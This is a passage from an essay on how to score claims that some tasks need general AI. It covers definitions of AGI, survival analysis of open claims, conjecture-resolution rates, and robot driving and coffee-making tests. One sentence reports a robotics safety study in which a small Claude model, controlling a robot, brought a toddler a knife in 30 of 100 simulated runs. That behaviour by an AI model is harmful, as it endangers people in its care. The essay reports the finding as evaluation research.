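Others disagreed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was sure Astra would fail at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Musser reports that two researchers who had championed the idea of AGI long before companies took it up were also unpersuaded. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and computing power. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things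 he could do himself, though it did them faster. Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good benchmark results, even across many tasks, are not enough to establish general intelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten areas of ability taken from a theory of human intelligence, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got 10 points in each of two areas and 0 in another.

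These people are partly measuring different things. Chen and his colleagues compare a model with one person, and no one person is good at everything. Walsh compares it with everything people can do, including trivial things. Bach cares about how efficiently a system learns, and a model could learn inefficiently but still do most tasks well. Helen Toner, whom gus1365199 quotes in *Summits and Goalposts*, says the best current systems meet some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others'.

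### Five claims and four dates

A scorer who calls the models general also has to give the date they became general, t(G). Five claims can serve as an example. Three are about chess, Winograd schemas and vision, and the other two are about translation and text prediction, if one generously accepts the later labels. Suppose that machines succeeded at chess in 1997, Winograd schemas in 2019 and text prediction in 2021, that a general-purpose model first translated well enough a year or two later, and that no machine yet sees as well as a person. The scores then depend on t(G) as follows.

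| Claim | Not yet arrived | Arrived September 2026 | Arrived 2021, with LaMDA | Arrived by 2019, with earlier language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fallen | Fallen | Fallen | Fallen |
| Winograd schemas | Fallen | Fallen | Fallen | Vindicated |
| Text prediction | Fallen | Fallen | Vindicated | Vindicated |
| Translation | Fallen | Fallen | Vindicated | Vindicated |
| Vision | Open | Task undone | Task undone | Task undone |
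| Share of resolved claims that were wrong | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The last column isn't far-fetched. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and according to Musser, Agüera y Arcas thinks even the first large language models were general, though barely articulate.

Brockman thinks AGI arrived at about the time of Astra. He and a sceptic would still score the four past claims the same way, because machines had done all four tasks by then. They would differ on claims that were still open. If general intelligence arrived in September 2026, none of those claims can ever be refuted, even if a plainly narrow system is the first to do the task. General intelligence would have come before the task was done, but it would be silly to treat that as evidence that the task needed it. A careful scorer therefore has to look at which system did the task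 as well as the date.

When a company has several models, it is easy to misjudge what any one of them can do. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI's systems can do together.

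Leaving out the disputed cases is reasonable, but it distorts the tally. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. However, the disputed cases are the ones in which a general-purpose model did the task, and only these could so far be vindications. Without them, chess is the only resolved claim left in the example, and the share of resolved claims that were wrong returns to 100%.

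### Fixing the threshold in advance

The alternative is to choose a threshold for general intelligence before looking at how the claims come out. The scoring system in *A Definition of AGI* could provide one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI, approves of this system because earlier psychological theory fixed its ten areas, so nobody can quietly drop the ones in which a model does badly. It also points out that the definition doesn't settle whether a model has an ability that it shows only when prompted. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a simpler rule, which treats success at eight or more of ten very different tasks as strong evidence of generality.

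Different thresholds would still give different dates, and no institution is responsible for choosing between them. OpenAI and Microsoft had a reason to care about the choice for a while, because an agreement between them made AGI a trigger for certain terms. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of Brockman's reply when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

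A threshold that rises after every success would be worse than a disputed one. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines with each advance, including chess and Go. If people keep doing that, t(G) will keep moving later, and AI-completeness claims will continue to be scored as wrong and never as correct, even if machines have had general intelligence for years.

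Refusing to call a successful model general is not always a case of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goal the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it could keep only written notes. ARC Prize, which runs the test, still declined to call Astra AGI, but it had said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games under the stricter conditions. ARC Prize therefore treats general intelligence as sufficient for the task, whereas an AI-completeness claim would treat it as necessary, so Astra's score does not refute any such claim by ARC Prize.

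## How should claims that are still open be counted?

A fair count should give an open AI-completeness claim credit for the time it has stood, without assuming that it will stand forever. A claim that has survived forty years of attempts on the task should therefore count for more than one made last year. Doctors face the same difficulty when they measure how long patients live after a treatment, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. Their methods, known as survival analysis, work for any event that may or may not happen over time. *Too much information*, a paper about programs that solve logical formulas, applies them to experiments in which waiting for every formula would have taken too long.

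### Time at risk

Let T be the age at which a claim falls, and C its age when somebody last checked. The record contains the smaller of these two numbers and a note of which one it is. If a claim is twenty years old and still open, the record shows only that T is greater than 20, and T may be infinite. Statisticians call this censoring. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* (Prinja, Gupta and Verma, 2010) explains that censoring rules out the usual ways of averaging survival times, because a censored case has no survival time to average yet.

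In an invented example of ten claims, five fell at ages 5, 12, 18, 25 and 37 years, and the other five are still open at ages 8, 15, 20, 30 and 40.

A claim is "at risk" for as long as it is standing and somebody is watching it. The fallen claims were at risk for a total of 97 years and the open ones for 113, which makes 210 years. The hazard is the rate at which standing claims fall. If it is the same at every age, the best estimate is 5 falls in 210 years, or about 2.4% a year. Leaving out the open claims would remove no falls but more than half of the years at risk, so the estimate would more than double to 5 falls in 97 years, or 5.2% a year.

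### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The hazard may well change with age, and in 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that doesn't assume otherwise. It estimates S(t), the share of claims still standing at age t, as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where the product runs over every age up to t at which a claim fell, dᵢ is the number of claims that fell at that age, and nᵢ is the number at risk just before. The analyst doesn't choose the intervals in advance. As *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* points out, the events themselves fix them.

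At age 5 all ten claims are at risk and one falls, so the estimate is 9/10. The claim that is open at age 8 is then no longer counted as at risk, since nobody knows what will happen to it at age 9. Eight claims are still at risk when the next one falls at age 12, and seven of them survive, so the estimate becomes 9/10 × 7/8, or 0.79. Later ages are handled the same way.

| Age at which a claim fell | Claims at risk just before | Fraction that survived | Estimated share still standing |
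|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 18 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.49 |
| 37 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |

Each open claim counts only for the years it has been observed. The median survival time is 25 years, the age at which the estimated share of claims still open first drops below half. About a quarter are still open at 40 years.

Open claims should be neither dropped from the record nor treated as permanent. Dropping them leaves a record in which every claim fell, with a median age of 18 years. This makes claims look too fragile, because it excludes the ones that have lasted. People who cite the tally make this mistake. Treating open claims as permanent implies that half of all claims will stand forever. This makes claims look too sturdy, because a claim that has survived for only eight years counts the same as one that never falls. A defender of AI-completeness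 who replied that half of the claims ever made are still standing would be making this second mistake.

The estimate is least reliable at high ages. The drop from 0.49 to 0.25 depends on just two claims, and if the one that fell at 37 had lasted until 41, the estimate at age 40 would still be 0.49. *Online tutorial on survival analysis for biomarker discovery* warns that these curves are easy to overinterpret, partly because the number of cases at risk shrinks over time.

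The method also can't correct for selection by fame. Of the three explicit claims about famous tasks, the one about chess failed after 18 years, the one about Winograd schemas failed after 8, and the one about vision is still open after 35. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that survive is one third, the same as a simple count, because the open claim is already older than the other two were when they failed.

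### Claims that never fall

If some AI-completeness claims are true, they will never fall, however long anyone waits. Medical statisticians have a model for this too, since some treatments cure some patients for good. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces it to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952. It is known as the mixture cure model, and for claims it reads

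S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t).

Here p is the share of claims that never fall, and S₀(t) is the share of the others still standing at age t. S₀ approaches zero as the false claims fall, so S levels off at p. The argument from the record is about p. If p is 0.1, a claim picked at random from the group has a 90% chance of being false, compared with 20% if p is 0.8.

p is very hard to estimate without a long wait. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that observation must continue past the age by which every case that will have the event has had it. Otherwise, a case that hasn't had the event when observation ends may be a permanent survivor or just a slow one, and we can't tell which from the data.

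They illustrate this with a trial of treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. With more than seven years of data from one group of patients, the curve is flat for over a year at the end, which suggests that many of the remaining patients will never relapse. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve shows no sign of levelling off. They also describe a study by Othus and colleagues, who fitted cure models to six cancer trials at an earlier and a later date. The early estimates of average survival could differ widely from the later ones, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable.

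For AI-completeness claims, go back to the hundred claims of which 50 were false, with each false claim having a 5% chance of falling in any year. About 32 fell in 20 years. Now suppose instead that all 100 are false but harder to refute, with about a 1.9% chance of falling each year. The expected number of falls is

100 × (1 − 0.981²⁰) ≈ 32.

After 20 years, both worlds have 32 fallen claims and 68 open ones, even though half of all AI-completeness claims are true in one world and none are true in the other.

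| Years since the claims were made | Fallen, if 50 are false and fall at 5% a year | Fallen, if 100 are false and fall at 1.92% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 20 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 | 39 | 44 |
| 40 | 44 | 54 |
| 50 | 46 | 62 |

The timing of the falls within the first 20 years does little to distinguish the two scenarios. The falls come slightly earlier when fewer claims are false, but the difference at year 10 is only about two claims, and chance alone would typically move either count by three or four. The two scenarios can be clearly told apart only after several decades.

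Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a rule by Selukar and Othus for deciding whether observation has lasted long enough to use a cure model. The rule accepts the model only if the estimated p is above 2.5% and the ratio S₀(t)/S(t) at the end of observation is below 0.05. The ratio is small when almost all the cases that will eventually have the event have already had it. In the world with 50 false claims, the ratio is 0.36/0.68, or about 0.53, after 20 years, and it doesn't drop below 0.05 until year 72. Hofstadter's claim about chess, the oldest of the three explicit ones, dates from 1979, so even if it were still open, it would be 25 years short.

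A flat stretch in the curve can also mislead. If most claims on a list date from the same few years and AI funding then stops for a decade, no claims will fall during that decade, and the curve will appear to have reached p. It will start falling again when funding returns.

### Why a claim drops out of view

Kaplan–Meier assumes that claims that drop out of observation at a given age have the same prospects as claims of that age that stay in. When their prospects differ, statisticians call the censoring informative.

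In the invented data, one claim was last seen open at age 8 and another at age 15. Suppose people stopped checking them because the tasks looked hopeless, and both claims were still open at age 40. With full information, the estimate at age 40 would be 0.44 instead of 0.25. Now suppose people stopped checking because ordinary software was about to take over both tasks, and the claims fell unnoticed a year later, at ages 9 and 16. The estimate would then be 0.19. The correct estimate therefore depends on why people stopped checking, and the original ten numbers don't include that information.

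No open claim can fall after general intelligence arrives, so its arrival would censor any claims still open. This censoring would also be informative, because the progress that leads to general intelligence probably brings narrow systems closer to many tasks as well, and claims would leave the count just when they were most likely to fall.

Pooling claims of different ages causes a related problem. The method lines claims up by age, so it treats a claim from 1980 and one from 2016 alike in their tenth year, even though computers were much weaker in 1990 than in 2026. Suppose the hazard was 1% a year until 2012 and has been 10% a year since. A claim from 1980 then had a 90% chance of lasting ten years (0.99¹⁰), and a claim from 2016 has a 35% chance (0.90¹⁰). An equal mixture of the two gives about 63%, which is wrong for both. The problem is worse because the claims that drop out of the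 calculation young are always recent ones. To estimate what will happen to a claim from 2018 after its first eight years, Kaplan–Meier uses what happened to older claims after their first eight, perhaps in the 1990s.

The remedy is to sort by calendar year as well, counting the claims that were open at the start of each year and the claims that fell during it. This takes more data, since ten claims spread over forty years leave most years with no falls. Falls in the same year also may not be independent. If one language model does eight tasks that people had called AI-complete, a naive calculation will count this as eight pieces of evidence about the hazard, when it is closer to one.

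### How long mathematical conjectures last

Lists of mathematical conjectures, which are statements proposed as true without proof, normally include the open cases along with the solved ones. Unlike AI-completeness claims, conjectures can be settled either way at any time, by a proof or a counterexample.

In *New Scientist* in 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used the time it had taken to solve 18 famous mathematical problems to forecast when someone would settle P versus NP. (P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) They estimated a roughly 50% chance that this would happen by 2024. A reader objected online that their sample included only solved problems.

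Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, redid the estimate with the open problems included. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and found usable dates for 144, of which 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were open. They simulated lists of conjectures and adjusted the waiting times until the simulated lists resembled the real one, including its ratio of settled to open cases. The simplest model that fitted was a constant hazard of 1% a year, or an average wait of 100 years. They estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be settled by 2024, and called the earlier figure "rather optimistic" but of the right order of magnitude.

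Even 41% looks too high. It equals 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance of a solution within 53 years at 1% a year, and 2024 is 53 years after Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was about 11%, and 2024 passed without one. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for a growing number of mathematicians, so the match with 41% could be a coincidence. Still, the mistake is easy to make with any open case, including an AI-completeness claim. If a claim has already stood for 40 years, its chance of falling in the next 10 is not the same as a new claim's chance of falling within 50.

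The research group AI Impacts made a similar collection, described in Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The group gathered conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020 and applied the Kaplan–Meier method. A constant hazard fitted the curve closely, with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half the conjectures are settled by then. Hisano and Sornette's figure of 100 years is the average wait. Under a constant hazard, the half-life is about 69% of the average wait, so their half-life is about 69 years. Their estimate implies a hazard of 1% a year and AI Impacts' implies 0.6%, a sizeable disagreement for two studies that both drew on Wikipedia.

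Both lists are still incomplete, even with the open cases included. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their data are missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve, since a conjecture usually has to resist for a long time before it becomes famous. Leaving out the quick ones makes the hazard look too low. Bergal mentions a bias in the opposite direction, which is that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it. Hisano and Sornette also found that several other curves fitted about as well as a constant hazard. They concluded that they couldn't make a meaningful forecast because mathematics had changed too much over the centuries and they had too little data.

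AI has since changed it much more. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about systems of polynomial equations open since 1939, and that others had verified the result by the next morning. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a challenge held that February, called First Proof, which gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half. The Decoder quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

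A hazard of 1% a year among 84 open conjectures means fewer than one solution a year on average. That pace is a poor guide to future progress because the half-lives of 69 and 117 years describe how fast people solved these problems, mostly without AI.

Updating the curve with the new results would also hide the fact that they came in a burst. The Jacobian conjecture would appear as settled at age 87. A conjecture from 1980 that a model settled in the same month would appear at age 46, and one from 2010 at age 16. A burst of solutions in a single year would lower the curve at every age, and someone who saw only the curve might conclude that conjectures had always been a little easier than people thought. The same would happen to a curve of AI-completeness claims if the first good language models refuted many of them.

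### Two open candidates in late 2026

**Driving anywhere without remote help.** Some people think a machine would need general intelligence to drive everywhere a competent person can, because drivers keep meeting situations that no rule covers. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is partly a social activity. For example, people wave each other through at stop signs and improvise an order when a traffic light is broken.

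The robotaxi service in question, Waymo, already carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), it had 3,000 vehicles providing over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. With about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, there are too few to drive the cars remotely. The assistants respond to requests from the cars, which can reject their advice.

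*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation of seven self-driving vehicle companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven use remote helpers and refused to disclose how often the helpers step in. Tesla's helpers can take over and drive the car at up to 10 miles per hour. The companies maintain that their vehicles can drive safely without assistance, but several also said that a car that can't reach a helper in time will typically pull over, so it stays safe by not completing the trip. Federal investigators also found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from its remote assistant.

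Driving "anywhere" is further off than driving "without help". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by November 2026. On 5 November three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) adds that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every other market the same day. Later that month Waymo issued a recall, carried out as a software update, over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic.

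The claim is therefore open at the demanding standard, while a claim that no narrow system would ever carry passengers through city streets without a driver would already have been disproved. Hogan expects engineers to meet the odd situations one at a time and solve them "recall by recall". If he is right, the demanding claim will also be disproved, without general intelligence. Outsiders may have trouble dating the event, because as long as companies keep the frequency of remote help private, an observer may learn only that the cars stopped needing it at some point between two disclosures. Statisticians call this interval censoring and can allow for it if they know both dates.

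Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a robot should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use the machine. People usually cite this as a test for AGI. It is an AI-completeness claim if they mean that only a generally intelligent machine could pass.

Robots can now do each half of the test to some extent. One half is working in an unfamiliar house. In September 2026 Brett Adcock, who runs the robot maker Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without any new training (Adcock, 2026). The robots tidied toys, made beds and folded towels, tasks they had learned elsewhere, but they were not asked to make coffee. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*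 (2026). Robots that had the same training on the tasks, but had not first learned from Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour, succeeded in 9%.

The other half is making the coffee. Digital Today reports that π0.7, a general robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence, makes coffee about as well as the company's earlier specialised models. However, it struggles to carry out a complicated job from a single command and works reliably only with step-by-step instructions. In an early experiment with an air fryer, it succeeded about 5% of the time. The researchers raised this to 95% by spending half an hour improving how they explained the task, but a robot alone in a stranger's kitchen would not have that help.

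*China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes something closer to the whole test. A household robot in Wuhan was told to prepare breakfast, and it fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served the meal in under eight minutes. But this was in a model apartment, and the robot's makers had only just begun to try the first hundred robots in people's homes.

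None of these demonstrations combines an unfamiliar kitchen, an unfamiliar coffee machine and a single instruction, so the coffee claim is still open. A general-purpose model may settle it. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, note that GPT-6 Astra has beaten the best models built specifically for robots at handling objects. In their simulations, which they designed to expose failures, Anthropic's Claude models often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a robot, and the small Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. If a model like Astra makes the coffee, scorers will disagree about the claim, as they already do about text prediction.

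## What happens to claims that were never precise enough to score?

The claim about coffee specifies what the machine has to do and where. Most lists of AI-complete problems are much less specific. A typical entry is just a name, such as "natural language understanding", "computer vision" or "dealing with unexpected circumstances", so two people can watch the same machine and disagree about whether it has refuted the claim.

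### What a scorer needs to know

Scoring an AI-completeness claim requires knowing the task, the standard of performance, the resources the machine may use, and the test for whether a machine is generally intelligent. People who make such claims usually specify only the task.

Resources such as time, computing power and human help matter even for chess. Ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, *AI-completeness* (Chow, 2007), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, discussed a suggestion by the logician Harvey Friedman. Friedman thought that a team of grandmasters could easily beat any computer under the time limits of postal chess, in which players can take days over a move. If he was right, machines had mastered chess under tournament time limits but not under postal ones.

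Chow called a problem AI-complete if the methods for building a machine that solves it would also yield machines that solve any other problem requiring intelligence. One of his tentative examples was producing first-rate, original mathematics, which AI models have since done, including the work on the Jacobian conjecture. Chow's version of the claim still holds if the methods that produced those models will also produce machines that can do everything else. The version based on the order of events is false if the models were not generally intelligent at the time. Both conditions could be met, so the same achievement could support one version and refute the other.

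People who agree to wait for "human-level" machines may be waiting for different things. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that OpenAI defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work and, unlike several other definitions, does not explicitly stress generality. Surveys of experts show that even descriptions that sound almost alike can produce very different forecasts. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the median date is 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but full automation of labour does not reach even odds until 2116. If both dates were right, a claim tied to full automation would remain open to refutation by a narrow system for 69 more years than a claim tied to the earlier milestone.

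### Three broad tasks

The Jargon File describes the language problem as building a system that understands and speaks a natural language as well as a human, without specifying which human. Yampolskiy distinguishes an imaginary "HumanBest", who can do whatever any person can do, from a "HumanAverage", who gives the average of everyone's answers. A machine could understand contracts better than the average reader but worse than the best contract lawyer.

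Small changes to the task matter as much as the standard. In 2012 Yampolskiy thought that machines such as IBM's Watson, which had done remarkably well against *Jeopardy!* champions, could already answer standalone questions. But he classed question answering as AI-complete if a question could refer back to earlier ones. Someone who wrote only that "question answering" needs general intelligence could have meant either a claim that had already been disproved or one that Yampolskiy believed he could prove.

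For vision, narrow systems have clearly done part of the task. In 2015 a model beat estimated human performance at classifying objects in pictures, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. But seeing as well as a person also includes noticing that a pan is about to boil over or that two people at a party are avoiding each other. A scorable version of the claim might be that no machine will make as few mistakes as the median adult on a specified video test until some machine has passed a named test of generality. The video test would use 1,000 short videos drawn at random from cameras in homes and streets, with a minute per question and no human help. This version is much narrower than "computer vision", and whoever made the original claim might reasonably say it isn't what they meant.

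The claim that "dealing with unexpected circumstances" is AI-complete usually includes the words "while solving any real-world problem". A machine that could do that would have general intelligence by almost any definition, so the claim is close to true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what narrow systems can do. If "any" is changed to "some", the claim was disproved long ago, because chess programs cope well with positions that nobody foresaw.

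Vague claims like these invite two opposite errors. People who cite the tally tend to count a broad claim, for example about vision, as refuted once a machine does a restricted version of the task, such as sorting photographs. People who defend such claims tend to count them as open while machines still can't do some part of the task. But a machine can do a task as well as a person without doing it perfectly, since people also misread pictures and misunderstand sentences.

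The choice between these rules can change the record a great deal. Suppose a broad task has 20 parts, and after the claim is made, narrow systems match people on one more part every two years. A scorer who requires a match on only one part will record the claim as refuted after 2 years, while a scorer who requires all 20 will not do so until 40 years have passed.

### Hofstadter's ten speculations

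Hofstadter's claim about chess was one of ten "Questions and Speculations" he published in 1979. The full list gives some idea of how many statements about AI are precise enough to score.

| | Question, in short | Hofstadter's answer | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will a program ever write beautiful music? | Yes, but not soon, and not before programs have emotions as complex as ours | Only with a test for beauty |
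| 2 | Will people explicitly program emotions into a machine? | No, emotions will be by-products of its structure | No, there is no agreed test for emotions in machines |
| 3 | Will a thinking computer add fast? | Perhaps not | No, "perhaps" is compatible with either result |
| 4 | Will there be chess programs that can beat anyone? | Only programs of general intelligence | Yes |
| 5 | Could one make a program smarter, or keener on baseball, by adjusting a few settings in its memory? | No | Only with a limit on "a few" and a test for which programs count |
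| 6 | Could one tune a program to act like you, or like me? | No | Only with a standard for "act like" and a test for which programs count |
| 7 | Does an AI program have a "heart", or is it just loops of trivial operations? | It depends on the level at which one looks | No, this is not a prediction |
| 8 | Will programs become superintelligent? | He doesn't know | No, he makes no prediction |
| 9 | Will AI programs differ from people? | Probably by more than most people differ from each other | No, there is no measure of the difference |
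| 10 | Will building an intelligent program tell us what intelligence, consciousness and free will are? | Sort of, depending on what "understand" means | No |

One of the ten is ready to score, three could be scored if someone supplied the missing details, and six can't be scored at all. Even the chess item sets no time limit for the games, though that hardly matters now because the machine wins on any reasonable reading of Hofstadter's claim.

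The music item is a second AI-completeness claim. Hofstadter wrote that a program able to compose as Chopin or Bach did would have to wander the world on its own and feel its way through life. He called the idea that a cheap mail-order music box might soon do it "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit", and quoted the passage again about 25 years later in *Sounds Like Bach*. A UC Santa Cruz notice for a symposium on computer composition presents his two claims together: a program that composed deep and original music, or became world chess champion, would have to be as sophisticated as a human. Emotional depth and experience of life are not quite the same as general intelligence, but a machine that had as much of them as a human would presumably have most other human mental abilities too.

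It is much harder to decide whether this claim has been refuted than it was for chess. In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI, a program written by the composer David Cope. According to *Sounds Like Bach*, Outlook India's printing of the same essay, the piece intrigued him because he had revered Chopin all his life. EMI only composed music, so if a convincing imitation is enough to refute the claim, a narrow program may have done so. But Hofstadter had allowed in 1979 that programs would produce "forgeries", which copy the surface of earlier music, and he had not explained how to tell a good forgery from the real thing. Looking back on his speculations about music, he wrote that he was "not quite sure" what to make of them.

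People usually quote the chess item from Hofstadter's list. Davis, reviewing the book with Deep Blue in mind, quoted it and none of the other nine. Readers who know the list only from such quotations will see one AI-completeness claim, which failed. The full list contains two, and the share that failed is either 50% or 100%, depending on whether one thinks EMI refuted the second. People quote the chess item partly because it is so easy to score, and in this case the easily scored claim was also one that failed.

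Davis went on to argue that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. He wrote that Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 by stepping back from the game and finding the machine's weaknesses, and that the ability to do this makes a reasoner immeasurably more adaptable. This may well be true, but it is a different claim and specifies no task or standard, so Deep Blue's win a year later could not count against it.

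### Attempts at a formal definition

Mathematics seems like a natural way to make vague claims precise. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) proposed a model of computation that includes a person. As Yampolskiy describes their "human-assisted Turing machine", a computer can pass questions to a human oracle, and problems are classified by how much of the work the person and the machine each do. In the simplest version, the oracle answers instantly. In other versions, the person may take time, be right only with some probability, or do better when paid. Shahaf and Amir wanted a measure of progress for AI as a whole, rather than a separate one for each problem.

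Yampolskiy defined AI-completeness using a human oracle that combines the abilities of all people. Under his definition, a problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a computer can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it in polynomial time. *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (Yampolskiy, 2012) kept the same definitions.

His main example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. The proof resembles Agüera y Arcas's argument about filling in blanks. The judge can ask the machine to solve any problem that people can solve in writing, so a machine that could pass every possible Turing test could solve them all.

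Chess does not meet Yampolskiy's definition because a board position holds too little information. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which gives at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 237 bits. That is roughly 30 typed characters, so most questions from a Turing test would not fit.

This argument's conclusion about chess is correct, but its reasoning has little to do with what people were arguing about. Hofstadter thought that excellent chess required a mind able to step outside the game. The size of the board doesn't show that he was wrong, because a task could have short inputs and still be beyond any narrow machine.

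The proofs also cover only machines that can handle every instance of a problem, whereas ordinary claims are about doing a task well enough. Programs likewise solve many large instances of NP-complete problems, although nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 "decisively passed" the Turing test in 2025. Yampolskiy's theorem doesn't imply that GPT-4.5 could do everything people can do in writing, because real judges have limited time and ask only some of the possible questions. To score a claim about the Turing test, one still has to say how long the conversation lasts and who the judge is.

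The oracle doesn't supply a standard either. Yampolskiy grants that problems in AI often have no single correct answer, and suggests combining the answers of many people. That would be reasonable for a labelling task, but it's hard to see how to combine many translations of a novel.

People who make AI-completeness claims rarely use formal definitions of the term. Alex_Altair and Costanza R note that, despite attempts to formalise it, the term usually describes a problem's difficulty qualitatively. One of their examples is graceful degradation, where a system keeps working tolerably when parts of it fail. A formal definition can't help to score that claim until somebody specifies the system, the failures and what counts as tolerable.

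### Changing the standard after the fact

The AI effect is the habit of deciding, once a machine can do something, that doing it never took intelligence. Hofstadter's 1979 book credits a version to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." A Scientific American writer describes a friend who thinks that machines already have humanlike intelligence and that most people in 1995 would have agreed if they had seen today's models.

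The AI effect doesn't necessarily distort the record. Someone who concludes from Deep Blue that chess never required thought is admitting that the claim about chess was false. The record is distorted when people change the terms of a claim. Raising the threshold for general intelligence makes more claims count as false, while raising the bar for the task, for instance by saying that a machine's work isn't *real* translation, keeps the claim open however good the machine becomes.

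gus1365199 replies that some standards were unclear from the start, and that a near miss can help people to see what they meant all along. A student in his graduate seminar had close friends whom she or he knew only through text online. Comparing them with AI companions brought out something the student hadn't noticed before, which was that the friends took it for granted they would meet if one of them travelled near the other. Nobody had invented this condition to keep the machines out.

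gus1365199 uses a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to tell clarification from evasion. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and worked out where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Earlier defenders of an Earth-centred universe kept adding circles to the planets' orbits, which fitted past observations but predicted nothing new. By this test, a critic who says a model doesn't really understand should say what it will fail at next. gus1365199 thinks the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles do this, because each new set tests abilities they specify in advance.

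Hofstadter's record holds up fairly well. In 1979 he wrote that music depended on emotion and that forgeries would come first. In 1996, after conceding chess, he still held that music and literature needed something more. This sounds like the AI effect, but his view of music predated the concession.

A scorer can accept that standards sometimes need clarifying without letting anyone rewrite earlier claims. The scorer records the clarified claim as a new one, dated from when somebody wrote it down, and leaves the original wording unchanged. An original claim that was too vague to score stays in the record as a vague claim.

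### Old forecasts and the missing share

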